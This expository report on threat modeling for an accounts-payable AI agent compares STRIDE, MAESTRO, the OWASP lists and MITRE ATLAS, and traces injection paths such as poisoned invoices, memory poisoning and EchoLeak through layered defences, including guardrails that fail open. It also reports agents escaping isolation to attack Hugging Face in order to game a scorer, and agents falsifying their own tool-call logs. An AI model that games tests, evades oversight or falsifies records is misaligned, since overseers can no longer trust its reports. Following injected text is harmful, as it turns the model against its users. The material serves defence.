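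Some harm only appears when several steps combine. If a human must approve any payment above $10,000, a supplier can split a false claim for $54,000 into six invoices of $9,000 each. An analyst who examines one payment at a time will find all six acceptable, so the split claim needs its own entry, T15. The camera purchase also depended on a combination of steps. Someone first loosened the rule that one part of the shopping agent used to check proposed authorisations against the user's request. The merchant's tool then returned a quote that named no payee. According to Aviv and colleagues, the attack fails if any step is missing. Kohnfelder and Garg knew that attacks can have several steps, but a table of separate threats doesn't show how one leads to another.

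### Extensions for AI agents and how well they work

Several researchers have extended or replaced STRIDE to deal with these problems. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, in the sense of parts of its architecture:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
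6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and with each other

Huang lists threats for each part and argues that older methods neglect unpredictable behaviour, goals that drift from their intended purpose, and interactions between agents. The entries on monitoring and security may be the most useful to the accounts-payable company. They cover attackers who falsify monitoring data or evade AI systems that do security work, so the LLM judge and the logs are possible targets as well as defences.

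*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but changes their meanings. For example, spoofing becomes the impersonation of a model, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. These are real threats, but a company that used only the new meanings could overlook the forged supplier email, which is probably among its most likely attacks. It is safer to add the new meanings to the old ones.

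*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) extends STRIDE with a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. It also automates threat modeling. Several models that can read images examine a system diagram, and a language model combines their findings.

There is little evidence that these methods work. Bandara and colleagues call ASTRIDE accurate, but they trained and tested it on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams. They report training curves and sample outputs, but no accuracy figures or comparison with human analysts. They also acknowledge signs of overfitting, so the models may do worse on diagrams unlike those they were trained on. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried STRIDE-AI on one chatbot that reads customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and two fixes reduced the attacks' success rate from 80% to 15%.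 This supports the fixes but does not show whether analysts find more threats with STRIDE-AI than without it. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, which shows that people can use the framework but not that it works better than the alternatives.

Two studies from 2026 do compare methods. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-aware methods to the small firm's email system and checked the results against OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. The STRIDE-based method identified three of the nine. It missed prompt injection, although the system reads emails and PDFs from outsiders. The other two methods each identified four, including prompt injection. None of the three found supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe. The study covered a single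 case, the researchers had to interpret which threats matched which risks, and they did not test MAESTRO or ASTRIDE.

The most direct comparison comes from Aviv and colleagues, who tested how many of the 48 payment threats in their MAESTRO-based catalogue a STRIDE analysis would find. They ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to produce such an analysis, once for each of their five architectures. Its 124 threat scenarios covered 19 of the 48 threats fully, 13 partly and 16 not at all. Two outside annotators with security experience agreed, after settling one disagreement, that all 16 missed threats were valid and distinct. STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability threats, such as gaps in the evidence needed to settle a dispute, and found only three of the seven at least partly.

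None of the 124 scenarios was new to the catalogue, but this doesn't show that MAESTRO makes STRIDE unnecessary. The same team built the catalogue and designed the comparison, a single automated run may do worse than a person who knows the system, and the study can't reveal threats that both methods missed. Aviv and colleagues also wanted to include ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI, but found no public materials for reproducing either analysis.

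It makes sense for the accounts-payable company to use STRIDE first and then check MAESTRO's seven parts for anything missing. Bishop Fox also expects analysts to end up using both. Even then, the company will have only a list of the threats its analysts thought of. If a stack covers every entry, the company should still expect some attacks that aren't on the list.

### The agent itself as a source of harm

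Aviv and colleagues attribute malicious behaviour only to people and organisations, so they trace any misbehaving agent back to someone who operates it or has compromised it. An incident in July 2026 shows why a buyer should also consider other causes.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised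 the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models. But OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover how well its safeguards worked. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

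The incident shows that an agent can pursue its task by means that its operator never allowed, without any attacker telling it to. It is weak evidence of how likely the accounts-payable company's own agent is to misbehave, because OpenAI's agents were doing hacking exercises and an internal research model drove most of the intrusion, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If the company rewards its agent for clearing invoices quickly, the agent might record a check that it never made. This is T16, and STRIDE has no obvious place for it. The closest thing in Kohnfelder and Garg's paper is the rogue administrator, whom they set apart as "beyond the basic threats" because software alone could do little about someone with so much power. Bishop Fox similarly recommends treating agents as potential insider threats.

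T16 also affects how far the company can trust its logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which agents had falsified the recorded results of their own tool calls. All the cases they found were small tests, though they may have missed subtler ones. If the accounts-payable agent can alter the records that the monitoring software reads, it may find nothing wrong. The company should compare the agent's account of each payment with the bank's statement, which the agent cannot edit.

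## What the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS cover and leave out

The accounts-payable company can look for threats missing from its table of 16 by comparing the table with threat catalogues, which are published lists of kinds of attack or risk. Three are especially relevant to agents: OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and MITRE ATLAS. They have different purposes, and none lists everything that can go wrong with an agent.

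### OWASP's list for language-model applications

The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software that includes a language model. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to OWASP (2026), and a vote among practitioners largely determines the order. Each entry is a broad category of risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the list, gives each entry's rank in this edition and the previous one.

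| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model depart from its intended behaviour |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Models, data or software from outside are compromised |
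| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use blocks the service or runs up its costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible output leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | The model reveals instructions or tool descriptions that users should not see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The searchable store of text behind the model has flaws |
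| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

For the first time, recorded incidents also affect the ranking. The project gathered 7,714 of them from public vulnerability databases and repositories of harm caused by AI, Cyber Security News reports, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents make up about a quarter of the ranking, and the vote makes up the rest.

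Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and it ranked fairly similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident record. The two rankings differed sharply for prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record, and it ended up seventh.

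OWASP, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says few successful injection attacks reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims often failed to notice injections or chose not to report them, so a buyer can't use a low count to judge whether current defences work.

OWASP's top-ten list ranks risks to help developers and security teams decide what to work on first. If OWASP had given more weight to incidents, prompt injection might have dropped off the list without becoming any less dangerous. The list leaves out every risk ranked below tenth, so covering all ten entries doesn't show that a vendor protects against the risks it omits.

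### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers models that act. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the LLM list is the first to draw this boundary, and it warns that neither list is complete on its own. The accounts-payable agent needs both because it has tools and persistent memory and can send money.

The entries, ASI01 to ASI10, are again broad categories. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they and other project leaders developed the list with hundreds of contributors. A review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Their announcement mentions thousands of comments but no numerical weighting like the one used for the LLM list.

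The organisers designed the entries in response to incidents, and their announcement names an incident for six of the ten. The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, and the example for memory poisoning is an attack on Google's Gemini. The announcement names no incident for identity and privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of human trust, though Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that none of the ten is theoretical.

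They call the list a "north star" and a shared language for people who secure agents.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is much more detailed than the OWASP lists. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS describes attacks in terms of tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as stealing credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations and to case studies that describe whole attacks step by step.

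Outsiders can propose entries to MITRE ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their help with the latest phase of work, including banks, a hospital group, Microsoft and several security companies. In October 2025, the security company Zenity supplied the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed specifically at agents.

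The ATLAS catalogue grows quickly, as two releases from autumn 2025 show. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the counts for release 5.0.0, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the counts for release 5.1.0, from November.

| | Release 5.0.0 | Release 5.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 84 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 56 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 |

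Release 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, and by May MITRE was publishing monthly updates. The November counts are a year old, so the catalogue is almost certainly larger now. A vendor that claims to cover "84 techniques" may be using an old release.

Entries also differ in how much evidence supports them. Since release 5.0.0, MITRE has given each technique a maturity level, and "feasible" means only that it has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, Arpashree's guide for the security vendor Akto, says that every technique traces back to something that actually happened, which is true only if laboratory demonstrations count.

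Some of the newer techniques fit the accounts-payable agent closely. In "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", a tool works as described until customers have approved it, and then its maker changes it. In another, an attacker uses the agent's own tools to collect passwords and keys. Arpashree found no technique named after MCP, so an analyst has to look for attacks on MCP servers under more general headings about agents' tools.

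ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it has no natural place for T14, in which the agent follows an unsuitable procedure, or T16, in which it records a check it never made. The rogue agents entry in the agentic list fits T16 well. T14 is close to the misinformation entry in the LLM list, because a wrong conclusion leads to a wrong payment.

Companies that sell agent security help to write all three catalogues. Palo Alto Networks contributed to the 2026 LLM list. Zenity contributes to ATLAS, and its chief technology officer sat on the agentic list's review board. These companies see a lot of attacks, so it makes sense to include them. But they probably notice the risks their products address more readily than other risks, and a buyer should consider this when a vendor scores well against a list it helped to write.

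### One poisoned memory, filed four ways

In threat T4 in the company's table, an email plants a false note in the agent's memory. Weeks later the agent reads the note, trusts it and pays an invoice it should have questioned. This threat fits into STRIDE and all three catalogues, but under different headings.

| Scheme | Where T4 belongs | What the analyst looks at |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering, or possibly elevation of privilege | Who can change the memory |
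| OWASP's LLM list | Prompt injection | The email that carried the instruction |
| OWASP's agentic list | ASI06, memory and context poisoning | What the agent stores and later believes |
| MITRE ATLAS | The memory sub-technique of context poisoning (AML.T0080) | The attacker's steps before and after the note |

The 2026 LLM list expanded prompt injection to include instructions that persist in memory. Invicti explains that an ordinary injection may end with the session, but one in memory can affect every later session that reads it. The agentic list treats memory as a separate problem. ATLAS distinguishes attacks on an agent's lasting memory from attacks on the text it is reading in a single session. An analyst can combine either with other techniques to describe the whole attack.

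In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) instead sort prompt injections by how the text manipulates the model, for example by imitating a trusted source or giving the model a reason to comply. They treat memory as just a delivery channel, so they group the false note with any email or web page that uses the same trick. They compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, and concluded that NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and the OWASP lists share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

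A vendor that scans incoming email could claim to cover prompt injection even if nothing checks the agent's memory. A vendor with a single memory scanner could count it once under each catalogue and report three items of coverage. The company should ask what happens to the false note when the email arrives, when the agent saves the note and when it reads the note again in a later session.

An agent can also save a false note to memory without an attacker, if it misunderstands a supplier. An analyst working only from ATLAS would probably miss this kind of error.

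### The comparison with 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure how much the catalogues cover. It scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty wrote it in response to a request for information from NIST. They work with Crew Scaler, an organisation that was applying for non-profit status.

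The team began with an 86-chapter technical description of how such systems work. A language model went through it part by part and proposed threats, and it had to explain why each one differed from those already known for single AI systems. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI then reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates for plausibility. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning, data leakage and identity. The team scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale.

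OWASP's agentic work ranked highest, with 65.3% coverage, and ATLAS reportedly reached 52.8%. But the paper also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which on an ordinary reading contradicts those figures. If OWASP covered 65.3% of all the threats, it must have covered at least 65.3% of the threats in at least one category, because an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it.

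The most likely explanation is that the percentages are average scores divided by the maximum score, not shares of threats covered. If the scale runs from 1 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed), 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96. The paper gives 2 as the lowest average one should expect of a framework. If "majority coverage" means reaching 2, OWASP could average 1.96 overall and fall short in all nine categories, provided its scores were very similar across categories.

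On this reading, the percentages overstate coverage, because a framework that addressed no threats would still score 33.3%. On a scale from 0% for no coverage to 100% for full coverage, OWASP's agentic work would score about 48% and ATLAS about 29%. This reading is inferred from the arithmetic, because the abstract does not give the formula. Without confirmation from the authors, quoting 65.3% as the share of threats that OWASP covers would be unjustified.

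Several items in the list of threats nearly repeat each other. Two describe, in almost the same words, chat interfaces that show a tool's output without making clear which tool ran. Several more describe approval screens that hide what the tools are really doing. A framework can therefore gain or lose points several times for covering or omitting a single problem.

The selection also favours some frameworks over others. The model had to propose threats that arise when agents work together, which suits OWASP's agentic project better than a catalogue of attackers' techniques. One of the nine categories is non-determinism, an agent's tendency to behave differently on different runs. This makes assurance difficult, but ATLAS was not meant to cover it. A language model's suggestions are also not evidence of what attackers do, and the team that drew up the threats also did the scoring.

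The safest finding is that five of the 193 threats are not covered by any of the 16 frameworks. Even if some of the five are far-fetched, combining all the frameworks would not produce a complete list.

### Where defences are thin

Together, the catalogues and the available products suggest that much defensive effort goes into injection. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's LLM list, and goal hijack, which is closely related, is first on its agentic list. Damianakis and Psounis found more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections, and the Agent Security Index listed 17 products in its injection filter category in November 2026.

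Availability, a system's ability to keep working, gets much less attention. Of the twenty entries in the two OWASP lists, only unbounded consumption is mainly about availability, although cascading failures can also stop a system. Unbounded consumption rose four places in 2026, more than any other entry, but the directory of products has no category for it.

Invicti says that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because a single crafted document can trigger a lot of expensive computation. The 2026 list also calls for limits on tokens and spending, and for automatic cut-offs. None of the accounts-payable company's five layers does any of this. Attackers can also use the input filter to get genuine invoices blocked (T10).

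Only one of the twenty OWASP entries, ASI07, covers communication between agents. Sunglasses calls this area a gap, and Palo Alto Networks offered little for it before July 2026.

These are signs of where effort goes, and a proper census of defences might look different. The scores from Nguyen and colleagues point to two other weak areas: non-determinism, which averages 1.231 across the 16 frameworks, and data leakage, which averages 1.340. But those scores measure written guidance, not how well any product works.

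Even prompt injection, despite all this attention, is not fully tested. Damianakis and Psounis sorted thousands of attacks from public datasets into six mechanisms and found that widely used benchmarks for agents test only some of them. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, contestants favoured the mechanisms that benchmarks underrepresent. A filter could therefore do well on a standard benchmark without being tested much against the attacks that determined people prefer.

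### Using the catalogues to find missing threats

The accounts-payable company should finish its own table before it opens a catalogue, for the same reason that it ignored its layers at first. People who start from a list of ten tend to stop at ten. After that, the comparison takes five steps:

1. Write down the edition of each OWASP list and the release number of ATLAS.
2. Go through the twenty OWASP entries. Beside each one, put the numbers of the threats that match it, a new threat, or the reason it doesn't apply.
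3. List the agent's tools and connections, and go through the ATLAS techniques that could make use of them. Then read the case studies about similar work.
4. Work in the other direction, looking for a catalogue entry that fits each threat in the table. Keep the threats that fit nowhere.
5. Repeat the exercise when the agent gets a new tool or a catalogue has a new edition.

The reasons in step 2 are worth writing out in full because they can stop being true. The company has only one agent, so it can set aside ASI07 today with the reason "no other agents". If a supplier's agent starts sending messages to the company's agent next year, anyone who reads the table will see at once that this reason no longer applies.

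For step 3, Arpashree stresses that a company first needs an up-to-date inventory of its agents, because otherwise it will test only the ones it already knows about. The case studies may be more useful than the individual techniques. In one, an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot for a vendor's bank details. An attacker has manipulated Copilot into giving the attacker's account number with convincing supporting files, and the employee transfers the money.

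Under Step 4, a threat stays in the table even if the catalogues don't list it. T15, the false claim split into six invoices, is an old kind of fraud with no obvious entry in either OWASP list, but it is still one of the more likely ways for this company to lose money. MITRE's separate fraud catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework, would be a sensible next place to look.

For this agent, the exercise might add five threats:

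| No. | Prompted by | Threat | Source of harm | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T17 | Unbounded consumption | One specially made document causes hours of computation and a large bill | Supplier or stranger | Incoming email |
| T18 | Hidden context exposure | A supplier gets the agent to reveal that payments of up to $10,000 need no approval | Dishonest supplier | Outgoing email |
| T19 | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | The maker of an approved PDF reader changes it so that it alters account numbers | Tool maker | Tool connection |
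| T20 | The Copilot case study | An employee asks the agent for a supplier's bank details, receives the attacker's and pays by hand | Stranger | Answers to staff |
| T21 | Misinformation | The agent misreads a European "1.540" as about one and a half instead of 1,540, and pays the wrong amount | Honest mistake | Invoices |

T19 would get past the gateway's allowlist because the tool is still on the list. In T20 the agent never makes a payment, so a permission broker that guards the bank connection receives no request to block.

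If the company trains or adjusts its own model, it should also consult NIST's draft taxonomy of 9 November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). The taxonomy groups attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This makes it easier to spot attacks that happen before the agent runs and to specify what each attacker in the threat model can do.

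None of these catalogues can show how likely a threat is at this company. The 6,639 incidents behind the LLM list come from public records about all kinds of AI systems, and a small firm with twenty suppliers faces different attackers from a bank. The catalogues also can't show that a defence works. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, but it doesn't give the share of attacks that each mitigation misses.

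When threats are listed separately, readers can also miss how one helps an attacker carry out another. A dishonest supplier needs the number it learns in T18 to split the claim in T15, but neither OWASP list has an entry for the two together. On its own, T18 looks minor because the supplier learns only that number.

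## Following attack paths through the layers

The accounts-payable company now has 21 threats in its table. Even if it added a column for each of its five layers and every threat got a tick from some layer, much as vendors do with OWASP's categories, an attack could still get through. A tick doesn't record which step of the attack the layer acts on or what it does there.

### A full cell and an open path

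In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (July 2026), Gore studied coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Gore mapped controls to OWASP's agentic list and tested whether existing products still work when a company builds them into the agent's harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools. One of the products scans "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can install.

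| Risk | Controls, or the reason for leaving the risk out |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Content filter, skill scanner |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Tool restrictions, sandbox |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Sandbox |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Tool restrictions, skill scanner, content filter |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Sandbox |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Out of scope: the agent has no long-term memory store |
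| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Out of scope: there is only one agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Out of scope: assumes an earlier compromise, and the usual controls don't suit a local coding agent |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | Out of scope: a lone researcher can't realistically simulate being deceived by the agent |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Out of scope: requires an agent that operates undetected across a wider environment |

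Gore ran 23 basic tests on two commercial agents, giving one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result. With the controls in place, Claude Code's score rose from 60.9% to 87.0% and Codex's from 45.7% to 69.6%. The content filter contributed nothing to either increase. It triggered on only one of the nine tests aimed at it, and it broke the skill scanner by flagging the scanner as an attempted prompt injection. Gore had to switch the filter off for all other tests and left it out of the final harness.

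Goal hijack still has a control in the table after this because the skill scanner remains, but the scanner only checks skills. If someone hides an instruction in a PDF or in the comments of a Word document, no dedicated layer checks it before it reaches the model. The final harness scored 44.4% on the nine content tests, so anyone who relied on the full cell for goal hijack would be badly misled.

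The same harness scored 100% on the other 14 tests. Gore designed these to check whether a control works at all, and only two of them concern tool restrictions. Those restrictions block file deletion when the agent uses its ordinary command tool, but Gore notes that a determined agent could bypass them by another route. The sandbox underneath would then have to stop the deletion.

Gore's reasons for leaving risks out are specific enough to check, and one of them looks doubtful. In one test, Gore asked an agent without the added controls to install a malicious MCP server, which the agent's harness did not support. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there instead. Neither agent had sent the other a message, but the first could reach a second agent on a machine that the threat model treated as having only one agent.

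### Three paths through five layers

An attacker usually needs every step of a path to work, while the defender only has to stop one. It therefore makes sense to put the steps in the rows of the table and the layers in the columns, and to ask four questions about each cell:

1. Does this step pass through the layer?
2. In what form does the layer receive it: the original file, extracted text, a tool call or a log entry?
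3. Can the layer stop the step, or only report it?
4. What happens to the step if the layer is down?

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 classes of defence with seven stages of an attack that begins with a prompt injection, from getting the text into the model to the final harm. Many of the defences apply to the first two stages. Only three address an attacker's continuing remote control of the agent, three address the attack's spread to other systems, and none addresses reconnaissance, where the injected prompt makes the model look for useful files and tools. The later stages matter in practice, because at least 21 of the 36 incidents and demonstrations in the paper went through four or more stages. The comparison covers general types of defence, so a company still has to fill in a table for its own products and settings.

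The accounts-payable company might start with three paths:

- **Path A:** Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to collect every supplier's bank details and upload them to a file-sharing service.
- **Path B:** An invoice falsely says that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent pays $9,000 to the attacker's account. This is a version of T11.
- **Path C:** A criminal with a supplier's password changes its account number on a web portal that feeds the supplier database. An employee asks the agent for the number and pays by hand. This is a version of T20.

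Suppose the broker lets the agent open only the record of the supplier whose invoice it is processing, and lets it pay up to $10,000 without approval. The LLM judge reviews payments, uploads and outgoing emails. A dash means the step does not pass through that layer.

| Step | Input filter | MCP gateway | LLM judge | Permission broker | Log monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Invoice arrives | Reads extracted text; may block | – | – | – | – |
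| A2. Agent requests all supplier records | – | Permitted tool; allows | – | Too many records; refuses | Can alert afterwards |
| A3. Agent tries to upload them | – | Tool not on the list; refuses | Reads the request; may block | – | Can alert afterwards |
| B1. Invoice arrives | Reads extracted text; may block | – | – | – | – |
| B2. Agent proposes the payment | – | Permitted tool; allows | Reads the payment and the invoice text; may block | Within the limit; allows | – |
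| B3. Bank pays | – | – | – | – | Records an ordinary payment |
| C1. Criminal changes the number | – | – | – | – | – |
| C2. Agent looks it up | – | Permitted tool; allows | – | Permitted record; allows | Records an ordinary lookup |
| C3. Agent tells the employee | – | – | – | – | – |
| C4. Employee pays on the bank's website | – | – | – | – | – |
| If the layer is down | Emails pass unscanned | Tool calls stop | Actions go ahead | Tool calls stop | No alerts |

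The stack stops path A at both the broker and the gateway. They apply different rules, and neither refusal depends on how the attacker words the hidden text. But if the text tells the agent to email the records instead of uploading them, the gateway will allow it because email is a permitted tool, and only the broker is then certain to refuse.

Path B passes through all five layers, but the gateway and the broker check only whether the agent may make payments of this size. Only the filter and the judge could detect the false story about the new bank before the money goes out, and both rely on text that the attacker wrote. An invoice convincing enough to get past the filter may well get past the judge too.

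Path C gets past every layer because none of them checks whether the account number is right. The gateway and the broker both handle the lookup, but they receive it as a permitted request for a permitted record. This is why it matters to ask in what form a layer receives a step.

### Why layers share blind spots

Sometimes an attack step goes through a channel that no layer checks. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for the AISIX AI gateway, states that its guardrails do not check files that an application uploads or downloads. A sentence that a guardrail would block in a chat message therefore passes in an uploaded file, and the usage records don't show that the check never ran. A company could also attach the right guardrail in the wrong place, since guardrails attached only to a model never inspect MCP tool calls, and those attached only to an MCP server never inspect traffic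 to the model.

Companies can easily overlook messages between agents as a channel for attack, because these messages don't pass through filters at the edge of the system. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. With no protection beyond the agents' own instructions, injections succeeded in 31% of attempts through messages between agents and 43% through tool outputs. Signing the messages cut the success rate of message injections to 2.8% but didn't change the rate for tool outputs. Sanitising text at every agent's boundary cut the rate for tool outputs to 9.5% but left message injections at 31%. The lack of effect on message injections is odd, because the sanitisers inspected those messages too, and Paul and Nandy don't explain it. Current agents may do better, since the models date from 2024 and the baseline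 rates are the worst results from three models. But a buyer with only one of these two defences would have left the other channel open.

Layers also fail together when they read the same text. The accounts-payable company's filter and judge both receive whatever the PDF reader extracts from an invoice. If the reader skips a line inside an image, and the agent's model can read images, the agent will receive an instruction that neither layer checked. A third text scanner would miss it too. Comparing the proposed account number with the one on file would be much more useful, because that check doesn't depend on anything in the invoice except the number.

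A shared model or supplier can have a similar effect. Brodt and colleagues warn that defences requiring several agents to agree before an action goes ahead remain "vulnerable to correlated failures". The risk is probably greatest when all the agents run on one model. Two products from different brands may also rely on the same model, so a buyer should ask which model each layer uses and who hosts it. A bad update or an outage at a shared host could affect both.

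Shared lists of trusted addresses create another weakness. In 2025, researchers showed that an attack called ForcedLeak could extract customer records from Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Brodt and colleagues, an attacker could spend $5 to buy an expired domain that was still on the allowlist. Any other layer that relied on that list would also have accepted the domain.

Identity systems can fail in the same way. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that if an agent's credentials also let it change the backups, a hijacked agent can destroy both the data and the backups. The accounts-payable company would have a similar problem if one administrator's account controlled the gateway, the broker and the logs.

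Some layers share an assumption about what they can trust. In an example from Paul and Nandy, a compliance agent reads a tool's response containing an instruction to approve every request. The orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, receives the compliance agent's approval and forwards it without checking it again. Adding more agents after the orchestrator won't help if they also accept that approval. Path C has the same weakness, because the agent and the employee both assume that the supplier database is correct.

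Finally, a layer may let traffic through when it fails. Engineers call this failing open, and the alternative, blocking traffic, failing closed. The default settings vary a lot, even among guardrails for the same gateway:

- LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a guardrail that fails open by default if it returns an error, takes longer than 30 seconds or gives no usable score. The gateway only logs the failure.
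- LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes another guardrail, which fails closed by default if the gateway can't reach it.
- Fiddler has two settings with opposite defaults. Its guardrail fails closed if the service is unreachable but open if one of its internal checks doesn't finish.
- TrueFoundry offers a mode called "Enforce But Ignore On Error", which blocks violations but lets traffic through if the guardrail itself fails. It recommends this mode as an intermediate step before strict enforcement.

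Failing open is reasonable for some businesses, because otherwise a guardrail outage can stop all work. But an attacker may be able to cause the failure. If one of the huge PDFs in T9 takes too long to scan, a filter that fails open will pass it to the agent unchecked. The accounts-payable company could compromise by blocking payments during an outage while allowing lookups, though some suppliers would then be paid late.

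### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

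The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential data into its answer in a form that made the employee's browser send the data out. Three of Microsoft's layers should have prevented this.

| Layer | What it was meant to stop | What it depended on |
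|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Malicious instructions reaching the model | Those instructions looking different from an ordinary request to a person |
| Link redaction | Answers containing external links that could carry data out | The software recognising every way of writing a link |
| Content security policy | The browser loading images from unapproved sites | Approved sites not passing requests on to unapproved ones |

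None of these conditions held. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the email seemed to be addressed to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the researchers found a way to suppress that.

The stack also had no layer that checked whether an outsider's email should be able to direct the use of confidential documents. Once an email had passed the classifier, Copilot could process it alongside internal files, and the email could influence what Copilot did with them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the core of the attack. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That rule would work however cleverly an attacker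 worded the email, but Copilot would sometimes ignore a genuine message that the employee needed.

A table of categories would have made Copilot look well protected. Reddy and Gujral assign the steps of the attack to five categories in OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications. Microsoft had controls aimed at several of those categories, including prompt injection and unsafe output. Ravia assigns the attack to three categories and argues that existing frameworks need finer divisions. Ravia's company has an interest in this argument because it sells guardrails against this kind of attack, but the case supports the argument.

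A table of steps would at least have had a row for the outgoing request, which might have prompted someone to ask what each approved site could do. They might still have missed the flaw, because Ravia's team had to go through the approved sites in detail before it found a suitable one. Customers could have done even less, because Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

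Reddy and Gujral also published a table showing which defences should block which steps of an attack like EchoLeak. They call the table theoretical and say they ran no experiments, but they also describe its ticks as "full coverage in our tests". The ticks are best read as the authors' judgements.

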